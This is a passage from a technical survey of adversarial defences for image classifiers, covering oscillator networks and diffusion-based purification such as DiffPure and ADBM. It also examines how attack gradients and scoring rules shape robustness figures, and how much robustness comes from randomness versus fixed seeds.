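The 49 copies can run in parallel. On a ResNet-50, they raised the total time per picture from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds. Lao and colleagues count it as a further advantage that an adaptive attack took eight times as long and needed 10.6 GB of memory for one ImageNet-sized picture. The memory isn't a real obstacle, because an attacker can compute the averaged features first and then work out the gradient for one shifted copy at a time.

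### A network of oscillators

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* introduced oscillatory predictive learning, in which repeated updates are part of the network itself. It replaces ordinary neurons with oscillators, each a vector of length 1 that can point in any direction, like the hand of a clock. At each update, the picture and the neighbouring oscillators exert a pull p on an oscillator x. The network keeps only the part of the pull at right angles to x, adds a learned rotation Ωx, and restores the length to 1:

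x ← normalise( x + γ · [ Ωx + p − ⟨p, x⟩x ] )

For example, an oscillator at (1, 0) might receive a pull of (0.5, 0.5), with γ = 1 and no rotation. The part of the pull at right angles to the oscillator is (0, 0.5), which moves it to (1, 0.5). Rescaling to length 1 then gives about (0.89, 0.45), a turn of about 27 degrees. If an attack disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours are meant to pull them back into alignment. Each picture goes through three blocks of three updates. Like the neural ODE defence, these updates adjust the activations step by step to each picture, though they do not minimise a stated loss.

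Training uses no adversarial examples. The network first learns to predict the features of one altered view of a picture from another, and then learns the labels. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, 358 times fewer than the adversarially trained record network of 2024 needed. The paper gives no running time at test, so the time added by the repeated updates is unknown.

The model's oscillators start in random positions, so its developers tested it using the version of AutoAttack for random models, with 20 draws per gradient. On CIFAR-10, it had 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% robust accuracy, compared with 74.97% robust accuracy for the best adversarially trained transformer.

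But PGD examples made on a separate ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than the white-box attack did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, below the transformer's. The developers acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figures further. They note that Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy at 81.81%, as expected if the gradients are sound. That check doesn't outweigh the transfer result, because the transferred examples do fool the network.

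Robustness also varies sharply between versions. Letting the oscillators turn in four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. The developers suggest that oscillators in two dimensions are too tightly coupled to follow the attack. Alternatively, the attack may find useful gradients only in the four-dimensional version. Even in two dimensions, two runs with the same listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%.

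A version without random starting positions scored 76.81%, although some of its training settings also differed. Evaluators could test it with the standard AutoAttack, which includes two attacks that AutoAttack's random version leaves out, and with examples transferred from several other networks.

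## How well does cleaning inputs with a diffusion model hold up?

Yoon and colleagues' purifier gained more robustness than any other defence in the 2022 re-evaluation. It relies on a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. An attacked picture is slightly unnatural, so moving it towards pictures that are more probable under the model should remove the perturbation. Two defences from 2018 had already used this approach. PixelDefend changes pixels one at a time to more probable values while staying close to the input. Defense-GAN searches for the output of an image generator that best matches the input, then classifies that output.

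Athalye and colleagues attacked both defences. PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Defense-GAN kept 55% on handwritten digits under a small ℓ2 budget, but the idea behind it is weaker than this figure suggests. Some of the generator's own outputs lie close to real digits and still fool the classifier, so accuracy would fall to 0% if Defense-GAN's search were exact. Its imprecise search alters these images enough to make that attack fail, and the 55% comes from a weaker attack that used BPDA.

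### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models generate much better pictures than these earlier models. During training, a network sees pictures with varying amounts of random noise and learns to estimate the noise. It can then turn pure noise into a picture by removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a ready-made diffusion model as a cleaner. Their defence, DiffPure, works as follows:

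1. Add Gaussian noise to the input, up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1.
2. Run the learned denoising process back from t* to 0.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step takes a single calculation:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1, when only noise is left. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image's pixel values are multiplied by 0.95 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about 41 on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image, five times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel.

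Denoising from t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps. In the common discrete version, each step computes

xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − βₜ · n(xₜ, t) / √(1 − αₜ) ) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

where n is the network's estimate of the noise and βₜ is the variance that the forward process adds at step t. The last term adds fresh noise z of size σₜ, so the same picture comes out slightly different every time.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much forces the cleaner to make up the picture's content, so it may draw a different object. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as the noise increases, and that there is a limit on how far the cleaned picture can be from the original. However, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *ADBM* that this limit is always at least as large as the perturbation, so it can't guarantee that the cleaner removes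 anything. In their tests of a faster version, raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 (out of 1,000) increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

The diffusion model needs no adversarial examples for training, and the classifier is left unchanged, but cleaning is slow. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, DiffPure took 10.56 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds at t* = 0.15, compared with 0.062 seconds for the classifier alone.

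### Differentiating through a hundred network runs

To get DiffPure's exact gradient, an attacker must apply the chain rule through 100 runs of a large network. Standard software keeps the internal results of every run until it has worked back through them, so the memory it needs grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2 GB diffusion model for 256 × 256 pictures needs up to 25 GB after five denoising steps. The fresh noise is a second obstacle, which the attacker needs EOT to handle. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that gradients can vanish or explode over such a long chain.

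Evaluators at first avoided the full gradient calculation. The simplest shortcut is BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in, as in the attacks on JPEG compression. BPDA left DiffPure with 81.40% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the attack's poor performance to the larger, structured changes that a diffusion model makes even to clean pictures.

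Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It treats denoising as a continuous process and recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, running from the cleaned picture back to the noisy one. Memory use stays constant because the method reconstructs the intermediate pictures rather than storing them. But the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Nie and colleagues checked this on a simple example with a known answer, where the error shrank with the solver's step size. They also found that making the steps ten times smaller barely changed DiffPure's robust accuracy.

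These checks overestimated DiffPure's robustness. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory. Their gradients were also approximate, but the same PGD attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% with them, compared with 74.38% with adjoint gradients.

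Gradient checkpointing removes the need to approximate. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and saves only the picture and the noise draw at each step. For 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, that takes about 2.5 MB. The attacker then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time from its saved picture and noise, and applies

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

Checkpointing keeps only one step's internal results in memory at a time. It gives the exact gradient for those noise draws but runs every step twice. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, confirmed that checkpointing matched ordinary differentiation to within about one part in a million and roughly doubled the running time. Their attack took 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 minutes for the less accurate adjoint method on the same hardware.

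Even so, few laboratories can run such tests on a full test set. Li and colleagues used 100 denoising steps, 20 EOT samples and 200 attack steps, so attacking one image took 400,000 runs of the diffusion network.

### One defence, four years of attacks

The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every attack averaged over 20 EOT samples at each step. The last two columns give robust accuracy with two different classifiers applied to the purifier's output.

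| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | adjoint | AutoAttack | 512 | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | shortened purifier | PGD, 200 steps | 512 | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | exact | PGD, 200 steps | 512 | – | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 510 | 45.69% | – |
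| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | PGD, 100 steps | 510 | 43.53% | – |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, vote over 50 runs | exact | PGD, 100 steps | 510 | 41.76% | – |

In 2022, DiffPure appeared to beat the best adversarially trained networks of the same size, but a year later it was far behind them. Most of the drop in its measured accuracy came when Lee and Kim changed both the gradient and the attack. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients, 63.60% under AutoAttack with better gradients, and 46.84% under PGD with the better gradients, so neither change would have been enough alone.

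The later rows are harder to rank because each figure comes from about 510 images, giving a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the images differ between papers. But Du and colleagues repeated the attack through a shortened purifier on their own images. Accuracy after a vote over 50 runs was 50.59%, almost nine points higher than with their exact gradients. An attack that uses exact gradients must also be thorough. Chen and colleagues used checkpointing in 2023 and still measured 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attributed to too few attack steps or EOT samples. When Li and colleagues doubled their own steps or samples, accuracy stayed within a point of 45.83%, so this particular attack has probably converged.

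AutoAttack is weak against diffusion cleaning, as it is against other random defences. On a five-step version of DiffPure, Li and colleagues measured 62.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD, both with exact gradients. They suspect that noise causes AutoAttack's rule for setting the step size to choose poorly. But Auto-PGD, which uses the same rule, did nearly as well as PGD in tests by Du and colleagues, who kept the image with the highest loss. AutoAttack's weakness may therefore come more from stopping at the first misclassification than from its step size.

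Nie and colleagues had run the recommended checks for gradient masking. Accuracy was 85.42% under Square Attack and 89.58% on adversarial examples transferred from the undefended classifier. Both attacks were weaker than the white-box attack, but random denoising hampers them too, so their failure was weak evidence about whether the gradients were masked.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. GDMP, a 2022 variant by Wang and colleagues, guides the picture back towards the input during denoising to preserve its content. It had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA, but Lee and Kim cut this to 24.06%. The guidance evidently preserves the attack as well as the content. Without it, the same purifier kept 38.44% accuracy. A stronger form of guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered robust accuracy to 6.88%.

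The energy-based purifier from *Stochastic Security* takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards more probable images. Its published accuracy was 54.90% under BPDA with EOT. Each step already follows a gradient, so an attacker who wants exact gradients needs second derivatives, and those of the original activation function are zero almost everywhere. Du and colleagues therefore retrained the purifier with a smooth activation function. The smooth version still had 49.80% accuracy under BPDA, but only 6.08% when the attack used exact gradients.

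Li and colleagues tested DiffPure with DDIM, a faster sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps, 42.16% with five and 41.41% with one. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 91.80%. The extra 99 steps had made attacks require more computation without making the defence much more robust. Dropping them also solves most of the speed problem. On an NVIDIA 3090 card, one step took 0.060 seconds per image and the original 100 took 4.42.

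On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from a published 40.93% to 22% with a ResNet-50 classifier, and from 44.39% to 34% with a WideResNet-50-2. They had the resources to test only 100 images, so the standard error is four or five percentage points.

### One run, a vote or the worst run

With a random purifier, the classifier's answer can change from one run to the next, so the measured robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts correct answers across runs. For example, three attacked images might be classified correctly on 95%, 70% and 30% of runs.

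| Picture's chance of a right answer | One run | Vote over many runs | Right on all of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | right | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | right | 3% |
| 30% | 30% | wrong | 0% |
| Average | 65% | 67% | 21% |

(The vote column assumes that all the wrong answers go to one class.) Scoring one run takes little compute, but the result is noisy. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 pictures three times, and single-run accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%. Accuracy from a vote over 50 runs ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%.

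Voting pushes each picture's chance of being classified correctly towards 0 or 1, so it can raise or lower accuracy. Under the weak BPDA attack, most pictures are classified correctly most of the time, and voting raised DiffPure's accuracy from 80.39% to 86.08%. Under PGD with exact gradients, voting lowered it from 43.53% to 41.76%. On clean pictures, voting raised accuracy from 88.82% to 93.33%.

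Scoring a defence by its worst run is appropriate when an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing a single run underestimates this risk. They also argue that EOT weakens the attack because it averages gradients from runs that require conflicting changes to the picture. Their attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool.

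Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) go further in *DiffBreak* and reject the idea that a diffusion model pulls attacked pictures back to natural ones. They prove that gradient-based attacks effectively target the diffusion model itself, which then produces pictures that suit the attacker. Nie and colleagues had tried attacking the diffusion model alone, pushing its output as far as possible from its input, and found this weaker than attacking the whole system. But an attacker who steers the output towards another class may need to change it only slightly. According to *DiffBreak*, the defence collapses once the test accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

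A worst-run score needs to be compared with the same score on unattacked pictures, however, because some failures happen without an attack. An unattacked picture that is classified correctly on 95% of runs would still fail at least once in ten runs 40% of the time. *Keep It Real* estimates a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps, and notes that some wrong answers occur on pictures that the system otherwise classifies correctly. Part of the drop from 40-odd per cent to figures like this comes from the scoring rule.

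The rule for counting a successful attack can also change unintentionally. DiffPure's published accuracy under *DiffAttack* was 46.88%. That evaluation counted a success as soon as any picture along the attack's path was misclassified in one random run, which gave the attacker many chances. When Du and colleagues saved the attacked pictures and cleaned them again, accuracy was 55.49% on a single run and 61.57% with a vote over 50 runs.

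*DiffBreak* also describes a different kind of attack, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the picture looks, without a fixed limit per pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of both one-step denoising and a newer form of DiffPure to 0.0% on 64 CIFAR-10 images. This result is not directly comparable with those at 8/255, but it weakens the claim that purifiers handle unfamiliar attacks well.

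### Training the cleaner against attacks

DiffPure's diffusion model was not trained on attacked pictures, so it works only if the added noise makes attacked and clean pictures almost indistinguishable. At t* = 0.1, however, about 95% of the perturbation remains beneath the noise. ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model of Li and colleagues, is trained to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

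The path that it learns starts at a noisy attacked picture and ends at the clean one. If δ is the perturbation, the picture at step t is

xₜ = (noisy attacked picture at step t) − kₜ · δ

with kₜ rising from 0 at the start of denoising to 1 at the end. At test time nobody knows δ, so Li and colleagues chose kₜ to make δ cancel out of the formula for each denoising step. The network's target during training is the Gaussian noise plus a multiple of δ.

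To find δ, they run three steps of PGD against the classifier, with the input passing through the cleaner first. They fix the diffusion time and the noise within each training step so that PGD doesn't need EOT. The classifier's weights don't change. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

Li and colleagues compared the result with DiffPure and with the record-holding adversarially trained network of 2023. The purifiers used five denoising steps and were tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images against PGD with exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 EOT samples. The adversarially trained network was tested against AutoAttack.

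| Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |

ADBM improves on DiffPure by 5.5 points at the usual budget, with a standard deviation of about two points on each figure. Adversarial training is 23 points ahead of ADBM at that budget, and the 2025 vision transformer would be 27 ahead. But ADBM leads adversarial training by 41 points under ℓ1 attacks and 34 under ℓ2 attacks. Neither defence was trained on those attacks, and ADBM was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. The same pattern appeared on images of house numbers and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On the ImageNet subset, adversarial training kept 50.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 25.2% for ADBM, but 23.8% under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 61.3% for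 ADBM.

This is the best argument for purification. However, the purifiers' figures could probably fall further, and an owner could also train a network against attacks under several norms at once.

A cleaner tuned with one classifier can also protect others. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with one WideResNet and placed it in front of a vision transformer. Robust accuracy was 28.9%, compared with 30.9% for a cleaner trained with that transformer and 25.0% for DiffPure. The cleaner does need to be trained on the kind of picture it will clean. When Du and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on photographs of food to clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 7.65% of attacked pictures were classified correctly.

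Lee and Kim tried to improve DiffPure without retraining it. They purify each picture eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more later, then repeat the process ten times and average the results. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.84% to 55.82%, still ten points below an adversarially trained network of the same size. Classifying each picture takes 4,700 runs of the diffusion network. On ImageNet at 4/255, their method reached 42.15%, ahead of the 39.11% they measured for adversarial training with the same architecture. That lead is doubtful, because they used approximate gradients and only 20 attack steps. DiffPure scored 38.71% in the same test, but 22% in a later test with exact gradients.

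Using better gradients, Lee and Kim found that putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network made it less robust, although Nie and colleagues had reported that it helped. A network with 69.03% accuracy under PGD fell to 58.24% with DiffPure in front of it, and to 52.97% with twice as many noising steps. The purified images differ from those the network learned to resist, and the purifier gives the attacker another component to exploit.

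Exact gradients are becoming the norm for testing new purifiers, but some evaluations still use other methods. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses exact gradients with PGD and EOT. *NADD* (2026) uses the adjoint method instead where the full calculation is infeasible. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients and 200 steps of PGD for its main tests, but switches to AutoAttack for comparisons with adversarial training, although it acknowledges that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models. On DiffPure, that switch raised measured robustness by 20 points.

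## When a defence is random, how much of its robustness comes from the randomness?

A diffusion purifier draws new noise for every query, so even an attacker who knows the whole defence can't predict exactly what it will do to a picture. The robustness that evaluators measure in such a defence could have three sources:

- **Averaging.** The defence combines answers from many points around the picture, so a perturbation has to work at most of them.
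- **Cleaning.** The processing shrinks the perturbation, and would do so whatever noise it drew.
- **Ignorance.** The attacker has to prepare the perturbation without knowing which noise the defence will use.

Noise has to be unpredictable only to keep the attacker from knowing it. Averaging and cleaning work equally well with the same draws every time, so researchers can look for the effect of the attacker's ignorance by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws.

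### Fixing the seed in three defences

Lucas and colleagues attacked random and fixed-seed versions of randomised smoothing, an energy-based defence and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10, using each defence's published code and the PGD implementation from its original evaluation.

The two versions of smoothing were equally robust when each prediction used about five or more noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original design. Lucas and colleagues therefore attribute this robustness to averaging. Different sets of noise draws give similar averages, so an attacker gains little from knowing which set the defence will use.

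The energy-based defence proposed by Grathwohl and colleagues in 2020 uses one network to classify images and estimate how probable they are. It adds noise to the input image, adjusts the result to make it more probable, and then classifies it. It can also run this process in several parallel chains and combine their results. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference at four perturbation sizes, whether the defence used one, two or five chains. Because a single chain involves no averaging, Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness to the adjustment step.

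However, equal accuracy is weak evidence if the attack works poorly against both versions. Attacks using exact gradients later removed most of the apparent robustness of a different energy-based purifier.

DiffPure, by contrast, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two patterns in alternation. With three, it matched the random version's 88%. Because one fixed pattern kept 76% of the random version's accuracy (67/88), Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising.

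The 88% makes that conclusion doubtful, because it nearly equals DiffPure's accuracy on clean pictures, which Du and colleagues measured at 88.82%. The attack had barely affected the random version, although later attacks with exact gradients cut its accuracy to between 43% and 46%. The result with three patterns is also suspicious. An attacker who knows all three can average their gradients exactly at every step, so three patterns should be easier to attack than an unlimited supply.

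### When the attacker knows all the noise

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a harsher test, the deterministic white-box setting, in which the attacker knows every random number the purifier will use. The purifier followed DiffPure's design but had a smaller diffusion network. It used noise when it corrupted the picture and again at each denoising step. The researchers revealed these two kinds of noise to the attacker separately and together.

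| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added to the picture at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

The attack used 20 PGD steps with exact gradients and a budget of 8/255 on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. At each step, it averaged over ten draws of any noise the attacker didn't know. Accuracy was less than two points lower when the attacker knew only the starting noise than when the attacker knew none of the noise. But when the attacker already knew the noise added during denoising, also knowing the starting noise lowered accuracy by 18 points. Either kind of noise can therefore hide much of what the attacker needs. A version using the DDIM sampler, which adds no noise during denoising, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the starting noise.

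In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) ran the same kind of test with 40 attack steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The random purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under plain PGD and 59.3% when the attack averaged over 15 draws. When the noise was fixed and known to the attacker, it kept 23.7%. On 200 ImageNet images at 4/255, they used BPDA because exact gradients took too much computation. Accuracy there fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

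Liu and Wei attribute the whole fall from 71.9% to 23.7% to the randomness. That overstates its effect, because plain PGD is a weak attack on the random version. Measured from the 59.3% instead, the fall is 36 points, not 48. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, a longer attack with 200 steps and 20 draws lowered the random version's accuracy from 47.27% to 41.02%, which is 24 points above the 16.80%. The 16.80% came from a 20-step attack and might also fall under a longer one, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

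### Why the fixed-seed results differ so much

All three studies tested a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 with its noise fixed, but their results range from 16.80% to 67%. The table compares their test methods.

| | Lucas and colleagues | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Liu and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | from DiffPure's published code | exact | exact |
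| Noise known to the attacker | starting noise, perhaps all | all | all |
| Perturbation budget | not reported | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Attack steps | not reported | 20 | 40 |
| Draws averaged against the random version | not reported | 10 | 15 |
| Scoring | not reported, AutoAttack software | one run | one run |
| Accuracy, random version | 88% | 47.27% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy, fixed noise | 67% | 16.80% | 23.7% |

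The gradients are probably the main cause. DiffPure's original evaluation used adjoint gradients, which Lee and Kim found overstated its robustness. If Lucas and colleagues used the adjoint gradients that came with the code, their attack would have been too weak against the fixed-seed version as well.

The scoring may also have inflated the 88%, because AutoAttack stops at the first misclassification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* changed AutoAttack to test each candidate 20 times, which lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%, about the same as under the paper's PGD attack. This flaw can't affect a fixed-seed model, which always gives the same answer for a given picture.

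It is also unclear how much of DiffPure's noise Lucas and colleagues held constant. They describe the starting noise as its only random component, but DiffPure also draws noise during denoising. If resetting the seed left that noise free to vary, their "deterministic" version was still random, and the attacker lacked information that greatly helped attackers in the later tests.

None of the three studies varies these factors one at a time, so the share of the gap due to each is unknown. However, one experiment by Liu and Wei comes close to isolating the effect of the attacker not knowing the noise. They made adversarial examples against a purifier with one fixed seed and tested them on the same purifier with a different fixed seed. The purifier kept 77.4% accuracy, compared with 23.7% when the seeds matched. It was deterministic in both cases, so the difference of nearly 54 points came from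 the attacker's ignorance of the noise.

That attack was unusually weak because it used only one seed. A better attacker would average over many seeds before attacking the model with the secret seed. This should work as well, on average, as an EOT attack on a single run of the random version, because in both cases the attacker has not seen the noise the model will use. The strong EOT attacks on the random version therefore indicate how well a secret seed protects against one attempt. They left accuracy at 41% to 46%, well above the 17% to 24% that remains when the attacker knows the noise.

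### What the cleaning contributes

Liu and Wei traced the accuracy that remains when the attacker fully knows the noise to a contraction. With the noise fixed, the purifier turns slightly different versions of a picture into outputs that lie much closer together. Random changes of up to 8/255 left the inputs at an average ℓ2 distance of about 1.00 from their centre, and the outputs at only 0.24 from theirs. Averaging can't explain the remaining accuracy, since these purifiers clean the picture only once.

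In the paper's measurements, purification moved attacked pictures further from the clean originals, from an ℓ2 distance of 1.08 to 3.64. This contradicts the usual explanation that a purifier moves an attacked picture back towards the original. The purifier moves the whole neighbourhood around a picture to a new place and shrinks it. The noise determines the new place, so new noise sends the same picture somewhere else. The noise had about 170 times as much effect on the output as the perturbation did.

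Liu and Wei measure the shrinkage with a compression rate. For a purifier f with fixed noise, a picture x and a small change η, it is

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 affects the classifier about as much as a change of 1.8/255 would without the purifier. The purified system should therefore resist about as many attacks at 8/255 as the bare classifier does at 1.8/255. The predictions below rely on this reasoning.

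| Purifier with fixed noise | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's design | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising without adding noise first | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM sampler | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions don't need gradients through the purifier, so their rough agreement with PGD is evidence that the remaining robustness is real and not another case of gradient masking. The middle row also shows that the purifier doesn't need to add noise to the picture first, since the fixed-seed version was more robust without that step.

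The compression rate describes how much random changes shrink, but an attacker can look for changes that shrink less, which may be why two of the three predictions were too high. *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* also found that the shrinkage is uneven. When clean and attacked pictures were given the same noise, they moved apart in the early denoising steps and only partly came back together near the end.

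Training can improve the cleaning itself. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports that training the diffusion model on perturbations that mislead a classifier raised accuracy from 47.27% to 51.46% against an attacker who didn't know the noise. It also raised accuracy against an attacker who did.

### Is ignorance real protection?

The two studies that tested known noise disagree about how to explain the lost robustness. Liu and Wei attribute it to gradient masking that EOT can't remove. They compared perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Perturbations made for two different seeds had a similarity of 0.08, and averaging over draws raised the similarity with the best attack on a given seed only to 0.17.

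*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* instead treats the effect as a real gain. The researchers gave an attacker a list of 128 noise sets, any of which the purifier might use. A gradient step based on the average over all 128 raised the loss much less than a step aimed at a single known set. They concluded that no single direction works well against every set.

The usual white-box rules support this second view because the attacker can't see the random draws made at test time. The attacker therefore can't tailor a perturbation to one draw, and can at best find the one that fools the largest share of draws, which is what EOT is designed to find. So the 16.80% is the robust accuracy of the fixed-seed purifier, not the random one.

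EOT may still miss perturbations that fool most draws. The test with 128 noise sets can't rule this out, because it used a single gradient step on 128 pictures. Longer attacks over more draws lowered the random purifier's accuracy further. The random image transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested are a precedent, since they withstood standard EOT but not a better attack.

More randomness increases robustness but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, extra random steps during denoising raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered its clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%, a change of about four percentage points in each.

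The protection also depends on keeping the draws unpredictable, which ordinary software doesn't guarantee. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) examined machine-learning systems and found insecure practices, such as setting the seed from a fixed string or the system time. An attacker who guesses the seed knows all the noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks that tamper with the random number generator to distort the noise in randomised smoothing, so that the defence reports a certified radius that is too large or too small. The paper notes that attackers have had such access in the past.

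### What happens when the attacker tries again

Even perfectly secret noise gives less protection against repeated attempts than against a single one. Suppose a random classifier labels a certain input correctly with probability p on each try. If the draws are independent, the probability that it is right on all N tries is pᴺ, which is about 0.37 for p = 0.99 and N = 100. An attacker who can resubmit the same picture and see each answer can exploit this without gradients or a new perturbation.

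Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking for something until they get it. A fixed-seed version is immune to it because its answer never changes. They state that its accuracy on an input is at least pᴺ, but this holds only as an average. If q is 1 for inputs that the fixed-seed version gets right and 0 for the rest, then averaging over inputs and over the choice of seed gives

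average of pᴺ ≤ average of p = average of q

If 1,000 inputs each have p = 0.99, the fixed-seed version gets 990 right on average, however often the attacker tries. The random version gets only about 366 right on all 100 tries. But the fixed-seed version always fails on the other ten inputs, while the random version has a 37% chance of getting each of them right on all 100 tries.

Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the predictions into votes. As the number of tries rose, the accuracy of randomised smoothing fell below that of its fixed-seed version at every group size tested, including the original 100 copies per vote. They applied no adversarial perturbation, so all of the decline came from chance errors.

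Larger votes help, but less when the decision is close. With two classes and a network that is right on 70% of noisy copies, a vote over 100 copies goes wrong about twice in 100,000 tries, so the picture has a 99.8% chance of being classified correctly in all of 100 tries. If the network is right on only 60% of copies, the vote goes wrong 2.7% of the time, and that chance falls to about 6%. An attacker can use a small perturbation to move a picture from the first case to the second. The smoothing method designed by Cohen and colleagues declines to answer when a vote is close, which would turn many of these errors into refusals.

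Tramèr and colleagues found an extreme case in a generative classifier from 2019. For each class, it draws ten random codes for the input, tries to reconstruct the input and its label from them, and scores the class by how well the reconstruction works. The scores varied so much that the classifier got an unaltered test input wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker who submits the same input 20 times therefore has a 64% to 88% chance of at least one error. Drawing more codes would reduce the variation but slow down each answer.

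The problem is worse for a purifier under attack, because each run has a much higher chance of failing.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also uses a deterministic method because of concern about repeated queries. It misleads attackers by altering the loss they can compute from the model's scores. A random version switches between a higher and a lower altered loss. An attacker can repeat a query until both appear, keep the higher one and use it to find an adversarial example, which takes only about five times as many queries.

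If a defender computed the seed from the picture, the same picture would always get the same noise, but an attacker could still make repeated attempts by changing one pixel slightly to get a new draw. Limiting the number of attempts would help more, although a group of attackers could split the attempts between them.

### What a fixed seed gives up

For randomised smoothing, fixing the seed removes the weakness to repeated attempts and barely reduces measured robustness, but it voids the certificate if the attacker knows the seed. The defender's estimate of the ideal vote is valid only if the sampled noise is independent of the picture. An attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns can look for a perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on most of them, even if the ideal vote would stay the same. In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, knowing the patterns gave the attacker almost no advantage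 when there were at least five of them, but this doesn't prove that a better attack would also fail.

A diffusion purifier loses far more robustness when its seed is fixed and known. Under the stronger attacks, following Lucas and colleagues' advice to avoid randomness whenever possible would cut a purifier's accuracy against a single attempt from more than 40% to about 20%. Keeping the seed secret would prevent this loss only until an attacker learned about the seed by querying the system.

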